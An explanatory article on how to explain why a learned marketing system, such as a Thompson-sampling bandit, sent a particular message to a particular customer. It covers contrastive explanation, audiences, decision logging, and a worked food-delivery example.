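# Explaining why a learned business system acted on a particular customer

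## How a system that learns decides what to send a customer

Delivery apps, shops, banks and phone companies decide every day which customers to contact and what to send them. Marketing staff used to settle this with rules. Many companies now leave it to software that tries different messages on different people, records what they do next and shifts towards the messages that seem to work. Its methods come partly from the study of bandit problems, named after the problem of a gambler who must find out by playing which slot machine pays best. They also come from reinforcement learning, the wider field in which a program learns from rewards instead of worked examples. Explaining one of the software's decisions means answering a customer, marketer or regulator who might ask why a particular customer got a particular message.

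When a hand-written rule decides what to send, it is easy to explain why a customer got a message. Suppose the rule is "if a customer has not ordered for 30 days, send a coupon". Anyone who can read the rule and look up the date of the customer's last order has the whole explanation, and the same explanation applies to everyone else who got the coupon. *Under the hood of AI Decisioning, part two*, by Bailey (2025), a post on the blog of the software vendor Hightouch, describes how marketers arrive at such rules. For example, they guess that people who buy electronics might want furniture, define the segment as everyone who bought electronics in the last 90 days, write the campaign, wait a week for results and adjust by hand. Because a person chose the 90-day window, a colleague can ask them why they chose it.

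A learned system chooses what to do using a *policy*, a rule that turns what the company knows about a customer into a probability for each possible action. The system learns the numbers in this rule, so nobody has to pick them. The *context* is the set of customer features the system had when it made the decision. An *action* is anything the system may do, such as send one of several messages, make an offer or stay silent. The *reward* is the number the system learns to increase, such as orders in the days after a message.

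*RIE-Greedy* (Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues, 2025) uses test data from an email campaign in which a company wanted customers to extend their service contracts. The data described each customer with 113 features, including how recently and how often she had been in touch. The company had 50 possible offers, which combined discounts, free months and credits. The reward was 1 if the customer extended her contract within three days and 0 otherwise. About three in a thousand customers extended. Over some 200,000 decisions, that makes roughly 600 successes, or about a dozen per offer, from which the system would also have to learn how the best offer varies with the 113 features.

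So the system has little evidence to work from, and that evidence is incomplete. The company learns what a customer did after the offer she got, but never what she would have done after a different one. It can learn how customers respond to an offer only by sending it to some of them. *Exploration* means choosing an action that does not look best now, in order to learn about it. The *propensity* of an action is the probability the policy gave it when the system chose it. A propensity of 0.9 means the system was very likely to choose that action, while 0.05 means it was unlikely to.

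A *single-decision explanation* is an account of why one customer got one action at one time. A *pattern-level explanation* is an account of how the policy treats groups of customers or situations. The two coincide under the written 30-day rule, since each coupon is an application of that rule. They can differ when a learned policy explores, because a particular lapsed customer may get something else even if lapsed customers mostly get discounts.

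### What the reward leaves out

"The system expected this message to do best" is probably the most common explanation of a learned decision, but it is only as good as the reward the system learns from. The result a company cares about often arrives too late to learn from, so engineers substitute something faster. Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services, wanted conversions within 30 days, but its push-notification system learned from a same-day signal. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) found that users who scored well on this signal did tend to convert, but the messages that scored best tended to convert worst, with a correlation of about −0.8 across messages. There were only five messages, too few to establish this firmly, as Lee and colleagues say, but in a later live test a one-day reward would again have promoted messages that ranked in the middle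 or near the bottom after 25 days. An explanation of any of those sends could have described the policy accurately and still given a false idea of what the message was likely to achieve.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviewed the confirmed commercial deployments and found that the learned policy usually controls only one narrow component of a system the firm already ran, such as whether to send a notification or how to tune a bid. Part of the reason for an action may therefore be an eligibility rule or a budget that the policy did not control. The survey lists recorded propensities among the features of a production system, but in its detailed account of YouTube, engineers estimated them with a second model because some of the programs that chose the videos were deterministic or outside the team's control.

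### Thompson sampling

A greedy policy, the most obvious way to use what a system has learned, sends each customer whatever currently looks best for her. It can get stuck on an early mistake. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions. Action 1 has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, action 2 in 400 of 1,000, and action 3 in two of only five. A greedy policy will keep choosing action 1 more or less forever, even though five trials are weak evidence and action 3 could easily turn out better than its record so far.

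One remedy is to choose some messages uniformly at random, regardless of the estimates, as Thumbtack did for 10% of traffic in its later test. This guarantees some data on every option, but it wastes trials. In the three-action case, random choice tries action 2 as often as action 3, although action 2 has almost no chance of being the best.

Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, is more selective about which actions it tries. For each action, the system keeps a probability distribution over how good that action might be, which is its "belief" in a purely statistical sense. For each decision, the system draws one random value from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. It then updates that action's distribution once the outcome is known. When rewards are yes-or-no, the system can use a beta distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and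 1. This requires only two running totals per action, one that increases with each success and one that increases with each failure. After few trials the curve is wide and occasionally produces a very high draw, but it narrows with more trials, so that draws land close to the average.

In the three-action case, this procedure picks actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. As Russo and colleagues stress, each figure is also the probability, given the data so far, that the action is the best of the three. A propensity under Thompson sampling therefore measures doubt about which action is best, which makes it more informative than the flat 10% of a lottery. It explains why about 18 decisions in 100 go to action 3, but not which 18 they are.

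Chance can also enter during training, where it is harder to see. Li and colleagues studied a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate, with no random draw. Its training procedure, however, splits the past data at random and uses one part to decide when to stop training, so two training runs on the same history can favour different actions. They showed that, with two actions, the resulting choice probabilities are close to those of Thompson sampling. Anyone who inspected a single trained model of this kind would find a fixed choice and might wrongly conclude that chance had played no part.

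The beliefs can differ between customers. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), a study of messages that encourage exercise, describes the common linear version. The system holds a normal distribution over a set of coefficients for how much each feature of the person and of the message adds to the expected reward. At each decision, it draws one set of coefficients from this distribution, uses them with the person's context to score each of four message types, and sends the highest-scoring type.

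### A system in use

*Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (Abboud, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployed system, which served 150 million users, in enough detail to follow a message from start to finish. All five authors work for Aampe, the company that sells the system, so the paper is a better source on how the system is designed than on how well it works.

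The raw material is a stream of time-stamped events: app opens, page views, clicks, purchases. The system condenses a user's events over some period into one outcome score,

Y = Σ w(event) × w(time),

a sum over everything she did. The event weight is the logarithm of a ratio, which compares how often the event occurs when a goal such as an order follows with how often it occurs when none does. Say that customers open a menu in 30% of the cases that lead to an order and in 10% of those that do not. The weight is then ln 3, about 1.1. An event that is equally common in both cases weighs nothing, and one that is more common when no order follows counts against. The time weight shrinks with distance from the moment of the message, by half for every half-life, and the operators choose the half-life.

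A high score after a message proves little, because the customer may have been about to order anyway. The system therefore estimates the effect by comparing before and after, and then subtracts the same comparison for users who did not get the message:

effect = (Y after − Y before, for her) − (Y after − Y before, for untreated users).

If her score rises from 2 to 5 on a Friday evening while that of similar untreated users rises from 2 to 4, 1 point of her increase is attributed to the message and the other 2 to Friday. Economists call this difference-in-differences. The estimate depends on which untreated users she is compared with. Using only the most similar person gives a noisy estimate, and using the whole user base gives a steady but biased one, so Abboud and colleagues aim for a group of near neighbours. The method assumes that without the message her score would have changed by the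 same amount as the group's, which nobody can check for a particular customer on a particular evening.

The system then reduces the effect to a yes or a no and uses it to update a beta distribution. The stated reason is interpretability, and the distribution's two running totals are easy to read. But a message that barely helped counts the same as one that brought in a large order.

Marketing staff break messages into separate *action sets*, such as tone of voice, offer and time of day, and the system runs Thompson sampling within each set rather than over finished messages. According to Wheeler (2025), *Why Agentic Systems Don't Operate Over a Huge State Space*, a post by one of the Aampe authors, each set has about 3 to 20 options, and the system keeps a beta distribution for every option and updates it for each user. Seven sets of five options allow 78,125 combinations, but the system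 needs only 35 distributions. When a user has little history, it also uses information from similar users. The system then compares the winning combination of options with the messages the user is eligible to receive and sends the closest match, even if it isn't exact.

This design makes it harder to explain why a customer received a particular message, because the system makes several draws to assemble each one. Suppose there are seven sets of options, the draws are independent, and each draw selects the option with the best estimate 80% of the time. Only 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of messages would then contain the best-estimate option from every set. The other 79% or so would contain at least one exploratory option, even though each draw strongly favours the best estimate. An explanation that labels the whole message "exploration" or "best guess" would be too coarse for most messages.

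The same system has since handled a task much like the example below. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) reports on an 11-month randomised trial at a delivery app, with 8.8 million users who had been inactive for a while. The system chose the messages for 90% of them, and the other 10% got the app's usual ones.

### Coupons, loans and blocked payments

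Related methods make decisions that affect a customer more than an unwanted notification does. Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025), in *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, built a policy for a US home-decor retailer that gives each of more than 20 million customers a daily coupon worth 10, 12, 15, 17 or 20%. For each customer, it picks the discount v that maximizes (1 − λv) × q, where q is her predicted chance of buying at that discount and λ is a penalty on larger discounts. An employee sets λ by hand every day to suit the budget, so a customer's coupon can shrink overnight even if nothing about her has changed.

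*Multi-Treatment-DML* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a borrower's risk would change with a different credit limit, interest rate or loan term at the ride-hailing company DiDi. It uses past decisions because random experiments with credit are too risky and repayment takes too long, and its model is built so that a higher limit can never lower the predicted risk. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained at eBay to pass or block each payment and tested on held-out real transactions. Nobody finds out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, and an older system had blocked 3.9 million of the roughly 6 million transactions in the training data, so about two thirds of them had no outcome to learn from.

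### One customer, two messages

An invented food-delivery app keeps the arithmetic small enough to do by hand. It can send a customer one of two messages, "discount" or "new restaurant", and its reward is orders in the days that follow. From past data the policy has estimated the lift of each message, meaning how many percentage points it adds to a customer's order rate:

- discount: 4, plus 1 if the customer has lapsed, plus 1 if she uses coupons
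- new restaurant: 5 for everyone

These are averages of beliefs, and the beliefs have a spread. The standard deviation is 1.2 points for the discount and 1.6 for the new restaurant. Both distributions are normal and the draws are independent. (In a real system the spread would differ between customers and narrow as data came in. Here it stays fixed.)

The customer in question has lapsed and uses coupons, so her means are 6 for the discount and 5 for the new restaurant. A greedy policy would send her the discount every time. A greedy policy with a 10% lottery would send it 95% of the time, because half of the lottery's picks would be discounts too. Under Thompson sampling the system draws one value from each distribution, and she gets the discount if its draw is the higher. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal. Its mean is 6 − 5 = 1, and its standard deviation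 is

√(1.2² + 1.6²) = √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2.

The discount wins whenever this difference is above zero. Zero is half a standard deviation below the mean, so the probability is Φ(0.5), or 69%, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The new restaurant wins with the remaining 31% probability.

She got the new restaurant.

In the app's customer base 40% have lapsed and 30% use coupons, and the one trait says nothing about the other. The same calculation then covers everybody:

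| Customer | Share of customers | Mean lift, discount | Mean lift, new restaurant | Probability of discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed, uses coupons | 12% | 6 | 5 | 69% |
| Lapsed, no coupons | 28% | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Not lapsed, uses coupons | 18% | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Not lapsed, no coupons | 42% | 4 | 5 | 31% |

Both of her traits raised the odds of a discount, but she received the message the policy usually sends to customers with neither trait.

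## Settle what the question is

If the lapsed customer in the example asks why she got the message about a new restaurant, her question could mean at least four things, and each has its own answer:

- *Why did the system pick this message, given its estimates?* The new restaurant's random draw was the higher one, as happens in 31% of decisions about customers like her.
- *Why did it have those estimates for her?* Its formula adds a point to the discount for each of her two traits, which puts it at 6 against 5 for the new restaurant.
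- *How did it arrive at that formula?* It fitted the numbers to what earlier customers ordered with and without each message.
- *Why does it try to increase orders in the days after a message?* Somebody at the app chose that reward.

Checking these answers means looking in four different places. The draw is in the decision log, if the app kept one. To see what her traits contributed, an analyst can use feature attribution, which divides a model's output among the customer features it used. Data attribution estimates how much particular past observations shaped the formula. The reason for the reward is in design documents or the memory of the staff who chose it. An answer can be right even when something is wrong elsewhere. For example, if the app had mistakenly recorded her as lapsed, the account of how it learned the formula would still be correct.

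*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of how people explain things to each other, includes an imaginary conversation that follows much the same route. A person asks a program why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, and the program replies that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. When the person asks where the eight came from, the program highlights the legs it counted. When asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost every eight-legged animal in its training data had the label "spider". When asked why it did not consider an octopus, it replies that its only function is to classify arthropods. The customer's case needs one more step because, unlike the labelling of the spider, it involved chance.

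Biologists have long made a similar division, which Niko Tinbergen set out in 1963 as four questions about an animal's behaviour: what mechanism causes it, how it develops during the animal's life, what its function is and how it evolved. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a version for machines, in which development covers training data and engineering methods, and evolution covers the incentives that shaped the dominant models. The formula and the draw would both count as mechanism in that version. They are worth separating in a system that explores, because here the formula favoured the discount but the draw went against it.

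The reward needs a different kind of answer because somebody chose it. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Physics explains how planets came to be round, but ball bearings are round because their designers had a reason to make them round. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that nobody can find such reasons by inspecting a model alone. In their example of credit scoring, a lender that wants to maximize profit may train its model to predict the expected profit from each applicant, while one that wants to avoid losses may train it to predict default. Two lenders can even use the same predictions of default for different purposes, if one of them is looking for people in underserved communities who will accept a high interest rate. If the food-delivery app's reward were based on profit,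 the cost of the discount would reduce it, and the system might then favour the new restaurant for this same customer.

### Rather than what?

One of Miller's main findings is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. He calls the event that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. People often leave the foil unsaid. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than open the window" or "rather than let Michael open it". "Because she was hot" explains why she did not leave the door closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either. Similarly, "The system expected this message to bring in orders" does not explain to the customer why the system chose the message over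 the discount, since it expected the discount to bring in orders too.

According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), a good answer must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Which cause qualifies depends on the foil the customer has in mind.

Suppose she is asking why the system took this action rather than offering the discount. Both possible results start from the same traits, formula and estimates of 6 and 5, so only the random draws can explain why she did not get the discount. Her traits cannot be the reason, because they made the discount more likely.

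If she means "rather than no message", the draws are irrelevant. The policy in the example has no option to stay silent, so the answer is whatever put her on the contact list, such as an eligibility rule. Even if silence had been a third option, with a lift of exactly zero, the system would have chosen it only if both draws fell below zero. The chance of that is less than one in a billion, because the discount's mean is five standard deviations above zero and the new restaurant's is just over three. Her estimates would then explain why she got a message, and chance in the draws would play almost no part.

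She may also mean "rather than what my neighbour got", if the neighbour received a discount. They got different messages because the system makes new random draws for each customer. In this app, no difference in their traits could explain it, because nobody has better odds of a discount than she does. Two people who both had her traits would get different messages 43% of the time (2 × 0.69 × 0.31). Under a fixed policy with no random draws, two customers would have to differ in some feature to get different messages.

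The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, add contrasts over time, such as why she got this message now but a discount last spring. Her features, the estimates and the draws may all have changed between the two decisions, so the company needs the records of both to tell which change mattered. Van Bouwel and Weber also deny that every why-question has a foil, because someone may just be curious how something came about. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a related objection from another philosopher, Ruben, who thinks older theories of explanation can handle contrasts well enough. Even if he is right, a company still has to look up different things depending on which foil the customer means.

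When a customer asks only "why did I get this?", it is simplest to ask what she expected instead. The default reading, "rather than not get it", is a poor substitute because a full answer would have to list every cause of the event, as Lipton showed. Miller also reports that people find probabilities unsatisfying as explanations unless a cause comes with them. A customer told "You had a 31% chance of this message" is left wondering why chance was involved. It helps to add that the app sometimes sends a message that looks second best to learn how well that message works.

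### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Even with the right foil, an analyst can explain the wrong quantity. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three things someone might want to explain about a learned policy. *Behaviour* is how the policy acts in a given situation. *Outcomes* are the consequences of acting that way, such as the expected reward. *Predictions* are estimates of those consequences, made by either the system or an observer.

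One of their examples is a self-driving car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, but the route to the left is exactly as long, so the arrow explains the car's behaviour but makes no difference to the outcome. The distance on the sign helps predict how much of the journey remains, even if the car steers only by the arrows.

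Beechey and colleagues use noughts and crosses to show what goes wrong when people confuse explaining a prediction with explaining behaviour. Their program and its opponent both play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw. In one position the opponent has two marks in a line, and the program must block the third square or lose. When Beechey and colleagues divided the outcome among the nine squares, the opponent's two marks got the largest shares, because a program without information about them might fail to block. When they divided the prediction instead, every square got zero, because the predicted result is a draw whatever the board looks like. Anyone who took those zeros as an explanation of the move would wrongly conclude that the opponent's threat had nothing to do with it. Several earlier studies had applied a standard attribution tool to predicted values, and Beechey and colleagues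 warn that reading such results as explanations of behaviour risks the same mistake.

The same piece of information can even raise one measure and lower another. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, a program guesses AA and gets the clue that exactly one letter is right, which leaves two possible codes. The clue helps the program choose its next guess and improves its expected score. It also lowers the predicted score, because a clue that no letters were right would have left only one code.

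This mistake is easy to make with a marketing system that scores messages, because the scores are predictions. Suppose payday adds 2 points to the lift of both messages, raising the customer's estimates from 6 and 5 to 8 and 7. A chart of what raised the score of the message she got would show only payday. But the gap between the messages is still 1 point and her chance of a discount is still 69%, so payday had no influence on which message she received.

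A lapsed customer who does not use coupons is more like the car at the junction. Having lapsed raises her chance of a discount from 31% to 50%. But if the estimates are right, either message adds 5 points to her order rate, so which one she gets makes no difference to her expected orders.

### Who is asking

People can have different questions about the same decision. *Explaining Explanations in AI* contrasts the builders of a system, who ask whether it works as intended, with the person it makes decisions about, who may ask whether she is being treated fairly or what she could do differently next time. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that many of these people do not need to look inside the system. A rejected loan applicant needs to know that her low income led to the refusal, and would learn little from how the software stores a variable called INCOME.

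The *customer* can use an answer to correct a wrong record, object to the decision or stop the messages. She will often want a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the system to decide differently. In the example, this would give her little to act on, because she already has both traits that favour a discount and cannot influence a random draw.

The *marketer* can rewrite messages, change who is eligible or add new options. One surprising message is a poor reason to make these changes when the policy sends it to nearly a third of similar customers. Knowing which customers tend to get which messages is more useful. A surrogate model, which is a simpler model that imitates the policy, such as a small decision tree, can show this. To find out whether a different policy would do better, the marketer needs off-policy evaluation, which estimates from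 one policy's records how another would have performed.

The *engineer* can repair the system. Single decisions help to locate faults, such as a "lapsed" label that nobody updated, and patterns show whether about 31% of customers like this one get the new restaurant. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. The friendly tanks were all in sunshine and the enemy tanks all under cloud, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Its answers were correct, so checking them would not have exposed the fault.

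The *regulator* can order changes or impose penalties. In Zednik's example, an examiner must find out whether a loan system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. The examiner usually has to compare many decisions to find this out, and needs the development documents that Selbst and Barocas call for to judge whether the system's purpose is acceptable.

One explanation is unlikely to suit all four. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that formal, accountable explanations can conflict with the simplicity that end users want. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) cites evidence that even a technically correct explanation can lead a reader to rely on a system wrongly if it does not fit her. If the app told the customer how her lapse and her coupon use affected her odds, she might conclude that her habits had kept her from getting the discount, when they had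 made it more likely.

Job titles are only a rough guide to what someone wants to know. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) describes interviews in which people took the viewpoints of roles other than their own. A marketer handling a complaint, for instance, may need the same answer as the customer. The scoresheet therefore lists types of question, including why, why not, what if, how to get a different result and what could change without altering the result. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for combining explanation methods, adds that the choice of method also depends on the available evidence and the consequences of error, which are more serious for a refused loan than for an unwanted notification.

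Researchers have not agreed on a standard way to classify the methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. The table below uses a simpler split between one decision and a pattern. A run of messages to one customer over several weeks would fall between the two.

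| Who asks | Question | Level | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Why this message rather than the discount? | One decision | Reconstruct the draw from the log |
| Customer | What would have got me the discount? | One decision | Counterfactual explanation |
| Marketer | Which customers tend to get which message? | Pattern | Surrogate model |
| Marketer | Would a different policy bring in more orders? | Pattern | Off-policy evaluation |
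| Engineer | Which features raised or lowered the chance of this message? | One decision | Feature attribution, applied to the propensity |
| Engineer | Which past data led to this estimate? | One decision or pattern | Data attribution |
| Regulator | Does the policy treat some groups worse than others? | Pattern | Comparison of propensities and results between groups |
| Regulator | Why does the system pursue this reward? | Pattern | Design documents and interviews with staff |

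## Reconstruct the decision from its records

A learned policy is only one of several things that determine which message reaches a customer, so an analyst should first find out whether the policy made the choice. The analyst does this by following the steps of the decision in order and checking which messages were still possible at each one. If only one was left, the explanation is whatever removed the others.

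Engineers have to prepare for this in advance, because some of the evidence disappears within days. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that chose news stories for the MSN homepage, among other uses. It records the context, the action and the action's probability at the moment of decision, under a key that later links them to the reward. A marketing system needs a longer record, because more can happen before and after the policy runs:

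| Step | What the log must hold | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control group | The customer's group at the time, and which program sent the message | Whether the policy chose the message |
| 2. Eligibility | Every candidate message, with the result of each rule | Whether the discount lost the draw or never took part |
| 3. Caps, consent, priorities | Message counts, consent status and any weights set by staff | Whether a limit or an employee ruled out the alternative |
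| 4. Features | The values themselves, not a link to her profile | What the policy knew, once her profile has changed |
| 5. Policy version | The trained model and its ID | What the estimates for her were |
| 6. Propensities and draws | The probability of each action, and either the draws or the seed that generates them | Whether chance or an override decided |
| 7. Match and delivery | What the draws picked, what the system sent and what arrived | Whether she got what the policy picked |

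### Before the policy runs

A control group consists of customers who keep getting the company's usual messages, for comparison. In the delivery-app trial by Jeunen and colleagues, about 880,000 people were in this group, and the learned policy could not explain any message they received. A message to someone in the treatment group may not have come from the policy either. In an experiment by Abboud and colleagues, both groups got the app's rule-based messages, and the treatment group also got the learned system's notifications.

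Eligibility rules can determine which message a customer gets before any draw takes place. Hightouch lets marketers restrict who can receive which action at three levels and limit a particular message to once a month per person. Suppose the food-delivery app had such a limit on discounts and the lapsed customer had received one two weeks earlier. She would get the new-restaurant message with a probability of 100% instead of 31%, and her traits and estimates would not affect the choice. If the log held only the winning message, nobody could tell whether the discount had been ineligible or had lost the draw.

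Frequency caps, which limit how many messages a person gets, are harder to reconstruct than they look. Microsoft's marketing software counts only commercial messages, over the 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days before each send, and ignores any sent before the cap existed, so a later count of the customer's inbox could easily give a different number. According to Aampe's *Frequency*, a help page for clients, a general limit of five messages a week and a separate limit of four for abandoned shopping carts allow one user to get nine a week. The client's delivery software may also apply its own cap, so the counts from both systems belong in the log.

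Braze makes delivery software of this kind. Its *Messaging diagnostics dashboard* lists the reasons Braze can give for not sending a message to a particular user, such as a cap, quiet hours, a missing subscription or the user leaving the target audience while the message was waiting. But to save time, Braze combines several basic eligibility checks into one "pre-check", and the recorded outcome does not show which one the user failed.

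Staff can also influence the choice. Aampe's *Label Weights* explains how marketers can raise the weight of a new food line, for example, or lower the weight of products that are running out. The change takes effect immediately and matters most for users with weak preferences. If the food-delivery app promoted new restaurants by adding one point to their estimate, both estimates would be 6 and the customer's odds would be even. An analyst who looked only at the learned estimates would still calculate a 69% chance of a discount.

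### What the policy knew

Features need a snapshot because other programs keep updating them. Agarwal and colleagues had seen systems that stored a reference to a database entry instead of its value, so anyone who looked it up later might find a different value. In the example, the message itself can change the features, so the records are most likely to mislead when the message worked. If the customer orders after receiving it, she is no longer lapsed. An analyst who opens her profile a week later finds a coupon user who has ordered recently. Both messages have an estimate of 5 for such a customer, so the analyst wrongly concludes that the policy had no preference.

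Agarwal and colleagues tested how much faulty records distort learning. They took a day of MSN data, put one error at a time into the part used for training, and compared the trained policy's predicted performance with its performance on later data. With correct records, the two were within 5% of each other. The gap grew to a factor of 1.2 when they replaced the browsing history with default values in a fifth of the records, 2.4 when they deleted demographic features, and 3 when they overrode 10% of the actions but left the original probabilities in place. These figures measure errors in judging a whole policy, but an explanation of a single decision would rely on the same bad records.

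The policy changes too. MSN deployed a new model every five minutes, so an explanation that cites "the policy" without a version number could refer to any of 288 models from that day. The Decision Service stores each model under an ID and attaches that ID to every decision the model makes. Without a stored copy, retraining on the old data may not reproduce the same model unless someone also saved any random choices made during training, such as the data split in the procedure that Li and colleagues studied.

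Computers usually take random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a sequence that looks random. The Decision Service builds the seed from the event's key and the application's ID, so an analyst can run the generator again and reproduce the draws.

Under Thompson sampling, the company must calculate the propensity separately, because it can't be determined from a single set of draws. For two normal distributions, the company can use a formula. In more complicated cases, it can repeat the draws many times and count how often each option wins. Aampe explains the propensities it shares with clients this way, as how often the agent would choose each option in 100 simulated messages. With only 100 repetitions, an estimate of a true 31% would typically be off by 4 or 5 percentage points. Companies that keep propensities usually do so to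 estimate how a different policy would have performed, rather than to reconstruct a decision.

### When the message is not the one the policy picked

The system that Abboud and colleagues describe sends the closest available message when none fits the combination of attributes it drew, so the message can have attributes that the policy did not pick.

Suppose the food-delivery app also drew a tone for the lapsed customer, playful with a probability of 60% and plain with 40%. Its staff have written three messages: a playful discount, a plain discount and a playful message about a new restaurant. In 12% of decisions (0.31 × 0.4), the draws pick a plain message about a new restaurant, which the staff haven't written, so the system has to change either the tone or the topic. If it keeps the tone, it sends her a plain discount even though the draw picked the new restaurant. This lowers her overall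 chance of getting the new restaurant message from 31% to 19%, and it accounts for 31% of the plain discounts sent to customers like her.

An analyst who had only the final message would assume that the discount had won. To find the mismatch, the analyst needs a record of the combination the draws picked and a copy of that day's catalogue. Finding it also changes what the company should do, because a marketer can fix the problem by writing one more message, while retraining the model would not help.

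Delivery can also go wrong. Braze marks a push notification as "sent" once it passes the notification to Apple's or Google's service, which does not guarantee that it arrives. A customer who asks why she never got a discount may have been sent one that didn't reach her. Messages can also arrive late. Braze's *SQL table reference* includes a separate table for messages on the chat app LINE that the system retries after a frequency cap has delayed them. To explain a retried message, an analyst needs the records from the original decision.

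### The lapsed customer's log

In the worked example, the log is complete and shows nothing unusual until the draws. The customer was not in a control group. Both messages were eligible, no cap or consent rule excluded either, and staff had not changed the weights. The system had correctly recorded her as lapsed and a coupon user, and the policy version that ran estimated 6 for the discount and 5 for the new restaurant. The draws were then 5.4 for the discount and 6.0 for the new restaurant. The app sent the new restaurant message, as picked, and it arrived.

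So the draws directly caused the choice, which went against the system's best estimate. Neither draw was extreme. The discount's was half a standard deviation below its mean, and the new restaurant's was about 0.6 standard deviations above its mean.

Without the draws or a seed, "chance" would be a guess based on having found no other cause. Staff can also determine what a customer sees, as at MSN, where editors lock breaking news in place and can override the model's choice. Suppose the app had kept only the probabilities, and staff had replaced 10% of messages with the new restaurant without recording it. About 38% of customers like her would then get the new restaurant (0.9 × 31% + 10%). In roughly a quarter of those cases, an employee would have chosen it, and it would be false to attribute the message to the draw.

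### Whether "by chance" is an explanation

The log contains the two draws that decided which message the app sent. The program compared 5.4 with 6.0 and sent the message with the higher number, so the draws fit only one outcome. That comparison is as ordinary a cause as any other step in a computer program. Without the draws, one could fairly object that "by chance, with a probability of 31%" explains nothing, because the app could have said the same about a discount, with 69% instead.

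The draws have nothing to do with her, which may still feel unsatisfying. The new restaurant drew 6.0 because of a seed, and a seed like the Decision Service's contains no information about what she likes to eat. An analyst who doesn't know that the explanation ends there might keep looking and wrongly blame her traits.

The percentage does help in judging whether chance is a plausible explanation when the records are incomplete. At 31%, chance is clearly plausible. But if the policy had given the new restaurant a probability of 1 in 1,000, while unrecorded overrides put it into 1 message in 100, an override would be about ten times as likely as a random draw to be the cause.

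### What removing the randomness would cost

The app could avoid having to explain chance by always sending the message with the best estimate. For customers like her, that would raise the expected lift from 5.69 points (0.69 × 6 + 0.31 × 5) to 6, a gain of about 0.3 points, or three orders per 1,000 messages.

In return, the app can correct its estimates. Those estimates give a 31% probability that the new-restaurant message is the better one for her, and in those cases it would be better by about 1.3 points on average. Knowing for certain which message is better would therefore add about 0.4 points per message (0.31 × 1.3), slightly more than the app loses to randomness while it is still learning. Without randomness, the app would still send the new-restaurant message to the 42% of customers with neither trait and could learn from them, but it would never test the assumption that the message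 works equally well on lapsed coupon users.

Aampe, which sells a system that explores, warns that without exploration, performance stagnates and the system fails to adapt when preferences change. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at Braze, found in simulations that the benefit of exploration depended on the setting. With two customer features, a greedy policy did poorly unless its training involved some randomness or they added well-tuned exploration. With all 113 features, added exploration made little difference, because customers varied so much that even a greedy policy tried many offers. They advise companies that want to add exploration to start by giving apparently inferior options less than 5% or even 2% of decisions. However, each simulation began with 1,000 randomly chosen offers, so none shows what happens to a company that never randomizes.

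By that standard the food-delivery app explores a lot, since about 17% of its messages have the lower of the two estimates. MSN explored more, choosing uniformly at random a third of the time, but news goes out of date quickly. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day and left it unchanged, it got 73% of the click rate of a freshly trained policy the next day and 46% the day after that. Those shortfalls come from stopping learning altogether, which is more drastic than stopping random draws, and restaurants probably change more slowly than headlines.

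### Execution records against feature attribution

Instead of working through logs, an analyst could apply a feature-attribution tool to the model. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. It starts with a task that suits attribution, in which a classifier decides from the text of a job advert whether the job is in IT. The researchers used two common tools, SHAP (based on Shapley values) and LIME (which fits a simple model around a single case), and both picked out sensible words. When the inputs were disturbed slightly, the ranking of words stayed much the same for a simple classifier (a rank correlation of 0.86) but changed more for a neural network (0.61).

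They then studied AI agents, here language models that carry out a task in many steps. One agent attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight, from the benchmark TAU-bench Airline. Another attempted 33 web-research tasks from AssistantBench. A separate language model, GPT-5, checked the record of each run for six kinds of fault, without access to the outcome. On the airline tasks, the fault that best distinguished failed runs from successful ones was losing track of the state of the task, which GPT-5 found in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. On AssistantBench, where only two runs succeeded, it found a poor choice of tool in 48% of the failed runs and in neither of the successful ones.

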